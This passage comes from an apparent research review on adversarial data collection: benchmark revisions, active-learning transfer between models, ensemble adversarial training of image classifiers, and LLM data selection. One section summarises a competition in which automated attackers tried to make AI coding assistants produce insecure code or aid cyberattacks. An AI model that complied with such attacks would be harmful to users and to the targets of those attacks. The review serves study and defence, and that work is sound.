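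The organisers now maintain a revised version called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs reports that in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones they had held back. If they judged "easy" by the performance of recent models, the replacement was a second round of selection, and newer models now share some of the disadvantage.

SimpleQA has had a similar revision. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions to remove wrong labels, repetition and an uneven mix of topics. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led this version with an F-score of 55.6, overtaking OpenAI, whose GPT-5 scored lower. The original screening had used OpenAI's models but not Google's. The change of leader is not clear evidence of a bias against OpenAI, however, because Google's researchers made the new version and their filtering also aimed to make it more challenging.

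### From test questions to training data

All four sets are tests, and their creators did not train models on them. They show that experts can still write questions that fool several capable models at once, and roughly how many attempts this takes, but not whether training on such questions would help a model outside the panel more than training on questions that fooled only one model. Screening also discarded material that might have been useful for training. The screen for Humanity's Last Exam rejected more than four attempts for every one it passed, and in the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, questions that failed to fool the model were nearly as useful as those that succeeded.

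*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon competition that collected training data against several systems. Ten university teams competed on the security of AI coding assistants. Five built automated attackers, which tried to make an assistant produce insecure code or help with a cyberattack. The other five built assistants meant to resist the attacks while remaining useful.

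In each of four tournaments, every attacker faced every defender in 200 conversations, each with up to five exchanges. After the organisers removed incomplete conversations, 19,683 remained. A program first checked the code for security flaws. If it found none, three human experts judged whether the assistant had complied with a malicious request, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 73 percent of the conversations for which the paper reports agreement, so some labels are uncertain.

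Each conversation involved only one defender, much as under the random-draw rule. But an attacker's rank depended on its average result against all five defenders, so a trick that worked on only one did little to improve it. The organisers also multiplied each attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. Defenders lost points if their assistants became less useful. The teams received the results after each tournament and could adapt before the next.

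All five defenders started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The teams trained it differently and added their own filters and instructions, but a weakness of the original model could have remained in all five. In this respect, the competition is closer to the RoBERTa ensemble in Adversarial NLI than to a mixture of architectures.

The attackers seem to have converged on a shared weakness. Most found it easier to obtain insecure code than explicit help with an attack, and they concentrated on insecure code in the later tournaments, much as the annotators in *Adversarial VQA* had turned to counting questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest penalising such imbalance when scoring attackers.

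To measure diversity, the researchers used a language model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers and calculated how far apart the lists were. They compared the average distance between conversations in the same group with the average distance between conversations in different groups:

| Conversations grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking team | 0.290 | 0.321 |
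| Defending team | 0.311 | 0.328 |
| Tournament | 0.302 | 0.327 |

Conversations from different attackers were about 11 percent further apart than those from the same attacker. The difference was about 5 percent for defenders, which play the part of the model in the loop. By this measure, the attacker mattered more than the defender, possibly because the defenders shared a base model or because many of their replies were similar refusals. The measure also covers the defenders' replies, so it does not isolate how much each defender changed what the attackers wrote.

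Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model that none of the defenders were based on. After training on 9,942 conversations in which the program had found no insecure code, the model's rate of producing secure code on an outside test rose from 72.6 to 86.0 percent. After training on 13,336 conversations in which the assistant had not helped with malicious activity, its rate of refusing malicious requests on another test rose from 57.1 to 73.9 percent. A model that refuses more may also refuse more harmless requests, which these two tests do not measure.

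The gains show that data collected against one group of systems can improve a model outside the group. Successful attacks contributed little directly, because the researchers had removed the conversations with the relevant kind of failure. Mistral learned from the defenders' good replies to adversarial requests, so some of the benefit may have come from imitating specialised assistants rather than from the difficulty of the requests. The training data also pooled conversations from all the teams. Testing whether five defenders were better than one would require training Mistral on an equally large set of conversations with a single defender, collected from attackers who had never faced the other four.

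## Experiments in which an algorithm selects or generates the training data

When an algorithm does the annotator's work, researchers can compare models in the loop cheaply and repeat each comparison many times. One study described below ran 108 combinations of task, model and selection method 20 times each.

No person guides the data collection in these experiments, so they don't show what a person would try next after watching a model fail. In active learning, the algorithm only picks from existing text. In the adversarial training of image classifiers, the algorithm reacts to the model, but only by changing pixel values.

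### Data that one model picks for another

Active learning starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a budget for labelling a few of them. Researchers train a model on a small random sample, have it score the rest of the pool, pay people to label the examples it is least certain about, and retrain it on the enlarged set. They repeat this until the budget runs out. Active learning selects examples before they are labelled, so it uses the model's uncertainty in place of its errors, which AFLite can count because its examples already have labels.

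Labelled data usually stay in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) therefore tested whether such data still help a different model. They simulated active learning by hiding the labels of existing datasets. Four of the datasets were for classification tasks: judging film reviews, judging product reviews, separating subjective from objective statements, and sorting questions by subject. The models were a support vector machine (an older method, here using word counts), a convolutional network and a recurrent network. Each model selected training data for itself and the other two, up to 10 and then 20 percent of the pool. The researchers compared the results, averaged over ten runs, with those from training on a random selection of the same size.

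They tried three ways of picking examples. The first used one model's uncertainty. The second used a committee of ten models and picked the examples on which they disagreed most. The third imitated a committee cheaply, by running one network several times with random parts switched off. The paper's full results give these counts of cases in which the picked data beat random data:

| How the examples were picked | Training the model that picked them | Training a different model |
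|---|---|---|
| One model's uncertainty | 17 of 24 | 20 of 48 |
| Committee of ten | 12 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| One network run repeatedly | 10 of 16 | 13 of 32 |

Models did better with selected data than with random data in 60.9 percent of cases when they had selected the data themselves, and in 37.5 percent when another model had. Many of the differences are under one point, so these percentages exaggerate the contrast. Still, models were more likely to do better with random examples than with examples another model had selected. When another model had selected the data by uncertainty, the recurrent network did better than with random data in only 2 of 16 cases, compared with 9 of 16 for each of the other two models.

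The results were much better for finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Lowell and colleagues used a neural network and an older statistical tagger, and data picked by one model helped the other in 15 of 16 comparisons, with one tie. On the larger dataset, the older tagger's F1 score was 73.8 when trained on a random tenth of the pool, 75.5 on data it had picked and 75.4 on data the neural network had picked. This may be because random sentences contain few names, so any reasonable model can pick better ones, but the paper does not test this. Model dependence evidently varies a good deal with the task.

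### What predicts successful transfer

The models in that study differed more from one another than most modern language models do. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on four classification datasets. Each run selected 50 examples at a time, up to 1,500. The researchers measured success over the whole run, so early failures counted as well as the final score.

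When one model picked data for another, the data were significantly better than randomly selected data in 40 of 72 cases, significantly worse in 17 and not clearly different in 15. When a model picked its own data, they were significantly better in 25 of 36 cases, significantly worse in 2 and not clearly different in 9. Much of the harm came early, and when the first 500 examples were left out, data picked by another model were better than random in 56 cases and worse in only 5.

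More than half of the 17 failures involved training ELECTRA on data that BERT or RoBERTa had selected. But the selection method mattered more than the pair of models. The entropy method, which selects the examples with the most uncertain predictions, succeeded in 10 of 24 transfers and did harm in 11. BADGE, which selects examples that are uncertain for different reasons, succeeded in 20 and did harm in 2.

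To explain this, Jelenić and colleagues measured how differently two models picked examples. They matched each batch from one model with the corresponding batch from the other, paired the most similar examples and averaged the distances between them. The model that had not picked the data tended to gain more when the two models' sequences of choices were closer, but the correlations between distance and gain were weak, between −0.11 and −0.38 across the four datasets. The distances varied significantly with the picking method but not with the pair of models.

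The researchers suspect that the three models have roughly the same decision boundary but differ in small patches along it. Entropy tends to take many similar examples from one patch, while BADGE samples along the whole boundary. The idea of a shared boundary is close to the assumption behind the Dynabench proposal that good models' boundaries lie near one another, but here it was offered only after the results were known. All three models are Transformers of similar ability, so the small effect of the model pair is weak evidence about more varied designs.

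The comparison suggests a way to improve adversarial collection that takes fewer resources than adding a second model. Annotators who find one trick that works can reuse it to write many similar examples, much as the entropy method can select many examples from the same region of the data. Limiting this repetition might make the data more useful to models that were not in the loop, even if only one model was.

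In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) made a stricter comparison, between training a model on data selected by another model and training it on data it selected itself. ELECTRA was less accurate when BERT selected its data, and vice versa. This loss largely disappeared when a distilled copy of the trained model, a smaller network taught to imitate it, selected the data. The uncertainty scores of a model and its distilled copy were usually more alike than those of unrelated models, so the two would have selected similar examples.

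For unrelated models, Tsvigun and colleagues have a larger model label more data instead of using an ensemble. A small model picks examples, people label them, and the larger model from which the small one was distilled trains on those labels. The larger model then labels the rest of the pool, the researchers remove labels that look wrong, and any new model can train on the remaining data. This substantially reduced the performance loss in all their experiments, and sometimes eliminated it. The method works somewhat like adding standard data to adversarial questions, since the new model also sees ordinary examples that the small model did not pick. They warn that it can backfire if the labelling model is much weaker than the new one.

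### Selection by committee

A committee of models picks examples on which its members disagree. *Adaptive surrogate models for parametric studies* (2019), a review of methods for replacing slow engineering simulations with fast approximations, distinguishes committees of a single model type from those that mix types. It describes a mixed committee of four regression methods that performed well against other ways of choosing samples. That result is about the accuracy of the approximations and doesn't show whether the chosen samples were useful to a method outside the committee.

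In the experiments by Lowell and colleagues, all ten members of each committee were the same type of model. Each member trained on a different random resample of the same labelled data, so the members varied slightly more than copies that differ only in their random seed. The results give no sign that a committee makes data more reusable. In the table above, data picked by a committee beat random data less often than data picked by a single model's uncertainty did, both for training the type of model that picked the data and for training other types.

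In one case, a committee selected much worse training data than a single model did. On product reviews, a convolutional network reached 74.1 percent accuracy when trained on a random fifth of the pool, 71.5 percent on data selected by a single recurrent network, and 65.2 percent on data selected by a committee of ten recurrent networks. Because all ten models were of the same type, the committee may have selected data even more specific to that type than a single model would. However, this dataset was the smallest of the four, and other committees did not cause a similar drop on it.

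Later results from chemistry are also mixed. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) compares ways to select training data for models that predict the energies of molecules and the forces within them. Selection by a committee of models beat random selection on some measures and datasets but not on others. Methods based on one pretrained model's internal representations were more consistent. The experiments used new datasets but only one family of models, so they also do not test reuse of the selected data by a different architecture.

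These results are at most weak evidence against an ensemble in the loop, because a committee selects different examples, those on which its members disagree. In the earlier arithmetic, models A and B shared 80 errors and each made another 120. If the task had only two possible answers, a committee of A and B would select the 240 examples that exactly one of them misses. It would ignore the 80 that both miss, because the models agree on them, but those 80 are the only examples the all-members rule would keep.

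### How a classifier learns to weaken its own attacks

Adversarial training of image classifiers is closer to adversarial collection because the algorithm creates examples that a model misclassifies. It changes the pixels of a correctly labelled picture so slightly that a person would still give it the same label. The model then trains on the altered picture with the original label.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed how this can go wrong when one model is both the target of the attack and the learner. The attack they studied takes a single step:

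1. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the model's error fastest.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction.
3. Train the model to classify the result correctly.

The second step assumes that the error keeps rising in a straight line. Training can therefore lower the error on altered pictures in two ways. The model can become harder to fool, or its error surface can become so sharply curved around each picture that the gradient points in a poor direction and the resulting alteration doesn't fool the model. Both look like success when measured with the same weakened attack.

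Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained this way on ImageNet. Before adversarial training, the single step achieved on average 19 percent of the increase in error that a stronger, repeated attack could find, compared with 7 percent afterwards. Direct single-step attacks made the trained model misclassify 26.6 percent of pictures, but the rate rose to 64.8 percent if the attacker first took a small random step away from the original picture, out of the curved region. The trained model could not weaken attacks calculated on an ordinary Inception v3, and these made it misclassify 35.6 percent of pictures.

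Pictures made with the adversarially trained model were also easier for other classifiers. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1 percent of them, compared with 39.2 percent of the pictures made with the ordinary model.

### Attacks from fixed outside models

To break this link, the researchers added attacks computed on other models that they had already trained and did not update. For each batch of pictures, they chose at random whether the attack came from the model in training or from one of the outside models, much like the random-draw rule. They then attacked the finished classifiers with pictures made using Inception v4 and two versions of ResNet, none of which they had used in training. For each classifier, they reported the highest error rate caused by any of these transferred attacks.

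| Classifier and its training | Unaltered pictures | Direct single-step attack | Worst attack from absent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, own attacks and two outside models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, own attacks and three outside models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
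| Inception-ResNet v2, own attacks | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, own attacks and two outside models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding two outside models lowered both classifiers' error rates by about 7 points on attacks from models not used in training. Error rates on unaltered pictures and under direct attack rose slightly. The outside models gave no real protection against stronger direct attacks, such as the one with the random first step.

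Adding a third outside model made almost no difference against absent models. Inception v3's error rate against them fell by 0.6 points, within sampling error for 10,000 pictures, while its error rate under direct attack rose by 13 points. The added model had a different architecture from the other two. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that greater diversity gives at most a marginal improvement and that the main benefit comes from separating the attacks from the model being trained. Their ImageNet experiments include no classifier trained with just one outside model, which would have tested this conclusion more directly. The classifiers trained with outside models also needed longer training, and the absent models were closely related to some of the outside ones.

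The researchers also made pictures intended to fool all three absent models at once. These were no better at fooling the trained classifiers than pictures made with one absent model at a time. This is some evidence that the all-members rule may not find examples that are hard for all models, though the experiment only used pixel changes that people can barely see.

The Inception-ResNet classifier finished first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defending against such attacks. But an updated version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that an attack published by Wu and colleagues in 2020 transfers much better between models and reduces this classifier's accuracy to 22 percent. It also cites a 2020 finding by Wong and colleagues that single-step training with a random first step can resist direct attacks if the step sizes are right, which fixes the original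 fault without an ensemble.

Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee had allowed for such a failure, because it limits a classifier's errors on future attacks only if those attacks are not, on average, much stronger than the ones used in training. The Dynabench proposal needs a similar condition, because annotators can collect only the kinds of examples they find with today's models.

### The study cited in support of ensembles

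Bartolo and colleagues cited *Strength in Numbers* in support of ensembles. In that paper, the ensemble is the classifier under attack. Grefenstette and colleagues contrast this with Tramèr's method, which uses attacks from outside models to train a different model.

A single adversarially trained network classified 44 percent of CIFAR-10's small images correctly after 500 steps of a strong direct attack. A larger network and a pair of separately trained networks each reached 47 percent, and a pair trained together reached 52 percent. A pair without adversarial training fell to 2 percent. Four networks trained together did barely better than two.

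The study's appendix gives reason to doubt that these results are evidence about reusable data, because the four jointly trained networks were less robust individually than together. Under the strongest attack, their accuracy was 49.7 percent together but ranged from 23.7 to 43.9 percent individually. One of them classified only 49 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers also never saved the altered pictures to train a model outside the group, so the study does not test what Bartolo and colleagues proposed.

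### Architectures and seeds in recent work

Automated experiments could settle whether varying the architectures in an ensemble helps more than varying the seeds. Researchers could train ten copies of one architecture from different seeds and one copy each of ten equally accurate architectures, have each group select examples from the same pool, and train models outside both groups on the selected data. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Recent work mostly measures how similarly existing models behave, which bears on only part of the question.

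The clearest evidence that changing the architecture makes models' predictions differ more than changing the training data comes from a distant field, stock-market forecasting. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (2025), forecasts from two models with the same architecture and different training data had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.38 for two models with different architectures and the same data. The study did not compare either change with changing the seed.

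*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found no clear advantage in mixing model families among four text classifiers. Whether two classifiers came from the same family explained 1.1 percent of the variation in how strongly they diverged, and the pair that diverged most came from the same family. The paper notes that, with only four models, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

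Language models differ in which problems they get wrong. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 practical calculations and found that the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. By the earlier formula, a model's accuracy on problems that an equally accurate model got wrong would be 62 percent of its usual accuracy at the lowest correlation and 35 percent at the highest.

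A harder problem for mixed ensembles is that models may be most alike on the examples they fail, which are the ones adversarial collection keeps. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal processing of 91 pairs of language models and found it more alike on problems the models failed than on problems they solved. The paper also found that differences in how models represent the input are a poor guide to choosing ensemble members, and it recommends choosing them by how differently they answer hard questions.

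*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* found that choosing models that produce text in different ways had only a modest effect on shared failures, partly because current models differ so little in this way. When the researchers held this difference fixed and chose models whose answers differed in meaning, the models gave the same wrong answer slightly more often. The researchers suspect that similar training data, architectures and methods are making models more alike. If so, a developer could combine models from many companies and gain very little.

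### Training data that one language model selects for another

Developers of language models often use a small model, usually from the same family, to choose training data for a large one, because scoring millions of examples with the large model takes too much compute. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that training examples influence small and large models in consistent ways, which supports the practice. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that, in some cases, data selected with a smaller stand-in was better for training a model than data selected with the model itself.

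How well selection works across model families depends on the selection method. *SPICE* (2026) chooses examples by their gradients, meaning the changes each would make to the selecting model's internal settings. When Qwen2 models of three sizes each selected a tenth of the data for training Qwen2-7B, its average score on a few standard tests was about 67 in each case. With a selector based on LLaMA2, from another company, the average was 65.9. Random selection gives 64.7 if the average covers the same three tests as the paper's other comparison of selectors. On that assumption, the LLaMA2 selector produced about half as much improvement over random selection as the Qwen2 selectors did.

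*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found less dependence on the selecting model with a method that selects examples similar to a few samples of the target task. Data chosen with a model from another family still worked well. Judgments of which texts are similar probably vary less between models than estimates of which texts would usefully change a model's parameters. As with BADGE and entropy, the selection rule can matter as much as the model that applies it.

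When a model writes the training data, a mismatch between that model and the one being trained can do more harm. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025), training on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to school mathematics problems raised a smaller Qwen model's average score by 3.0 points over the paper's ordinary fine-tuning baseline. The same solutions lowered the score of OLMo2-7B, a model from another family, by 4.7 points. Training OLMo2 only on the parts of each solution that the paper's method marked as critical recovered 4.8 points, so much of the harm seems to have come from Qwen's writing style rather than the mathematics. Human annotators do not write in the style of the model they are trying to fool, so this dependence should be weaker in their data.

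*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies selection to test data instead of training data. It uses one model to choose which test items people should label, then weights the items to correct for the non-random selection. In one comparison with 400 labelled items, the error in estimating the performance of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 0.306 with random items, 0.133 when the much smaller Gemma 3 chose them and 0.099 when Llama 2 chose its own. Selection by a model from another family therefore kept most of the benefit. Test builders cannot apply the same correction to questions that people write to fool a model, because nobody knows how likely an annotator was to think of each question.

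### From algorithms to annotators

The active learning results apply most directly to selection. They show that data chosen to suit one model can be worse than random data for another, which is a risk when a developer keeps only the examples that fool the model. They probably overstate the risk for a dataset that keeps everything annotators write. In the randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues, most of the training benefit came from steering, which active learning does not involve.

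Ensemble adversarial training applies only partly to data collection with human annotators. Its main benefit was that the model in training could no longer weaken the attacks used to train it. Annotators do not follow a gradient, so curvature of the model's loss around an example cannot mislead them in the same way. If a developer uses the finished dataset to train a model that was not in the loop, that model had no influence on the examples, so it is already separate from the source of the attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues had to arrange. An ensemble could still add variety, but the results with a third outside model in their experiment suggest that this may help little.

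However, the algorithm made only small changes to each picture's pixels, whichever model it attacked, while an annotator who faces a different model can change the topic, the wording or the type of reasoning. Adding a second architecture could therefore change the data more when people write the examples than it did when the algorithm generated them.
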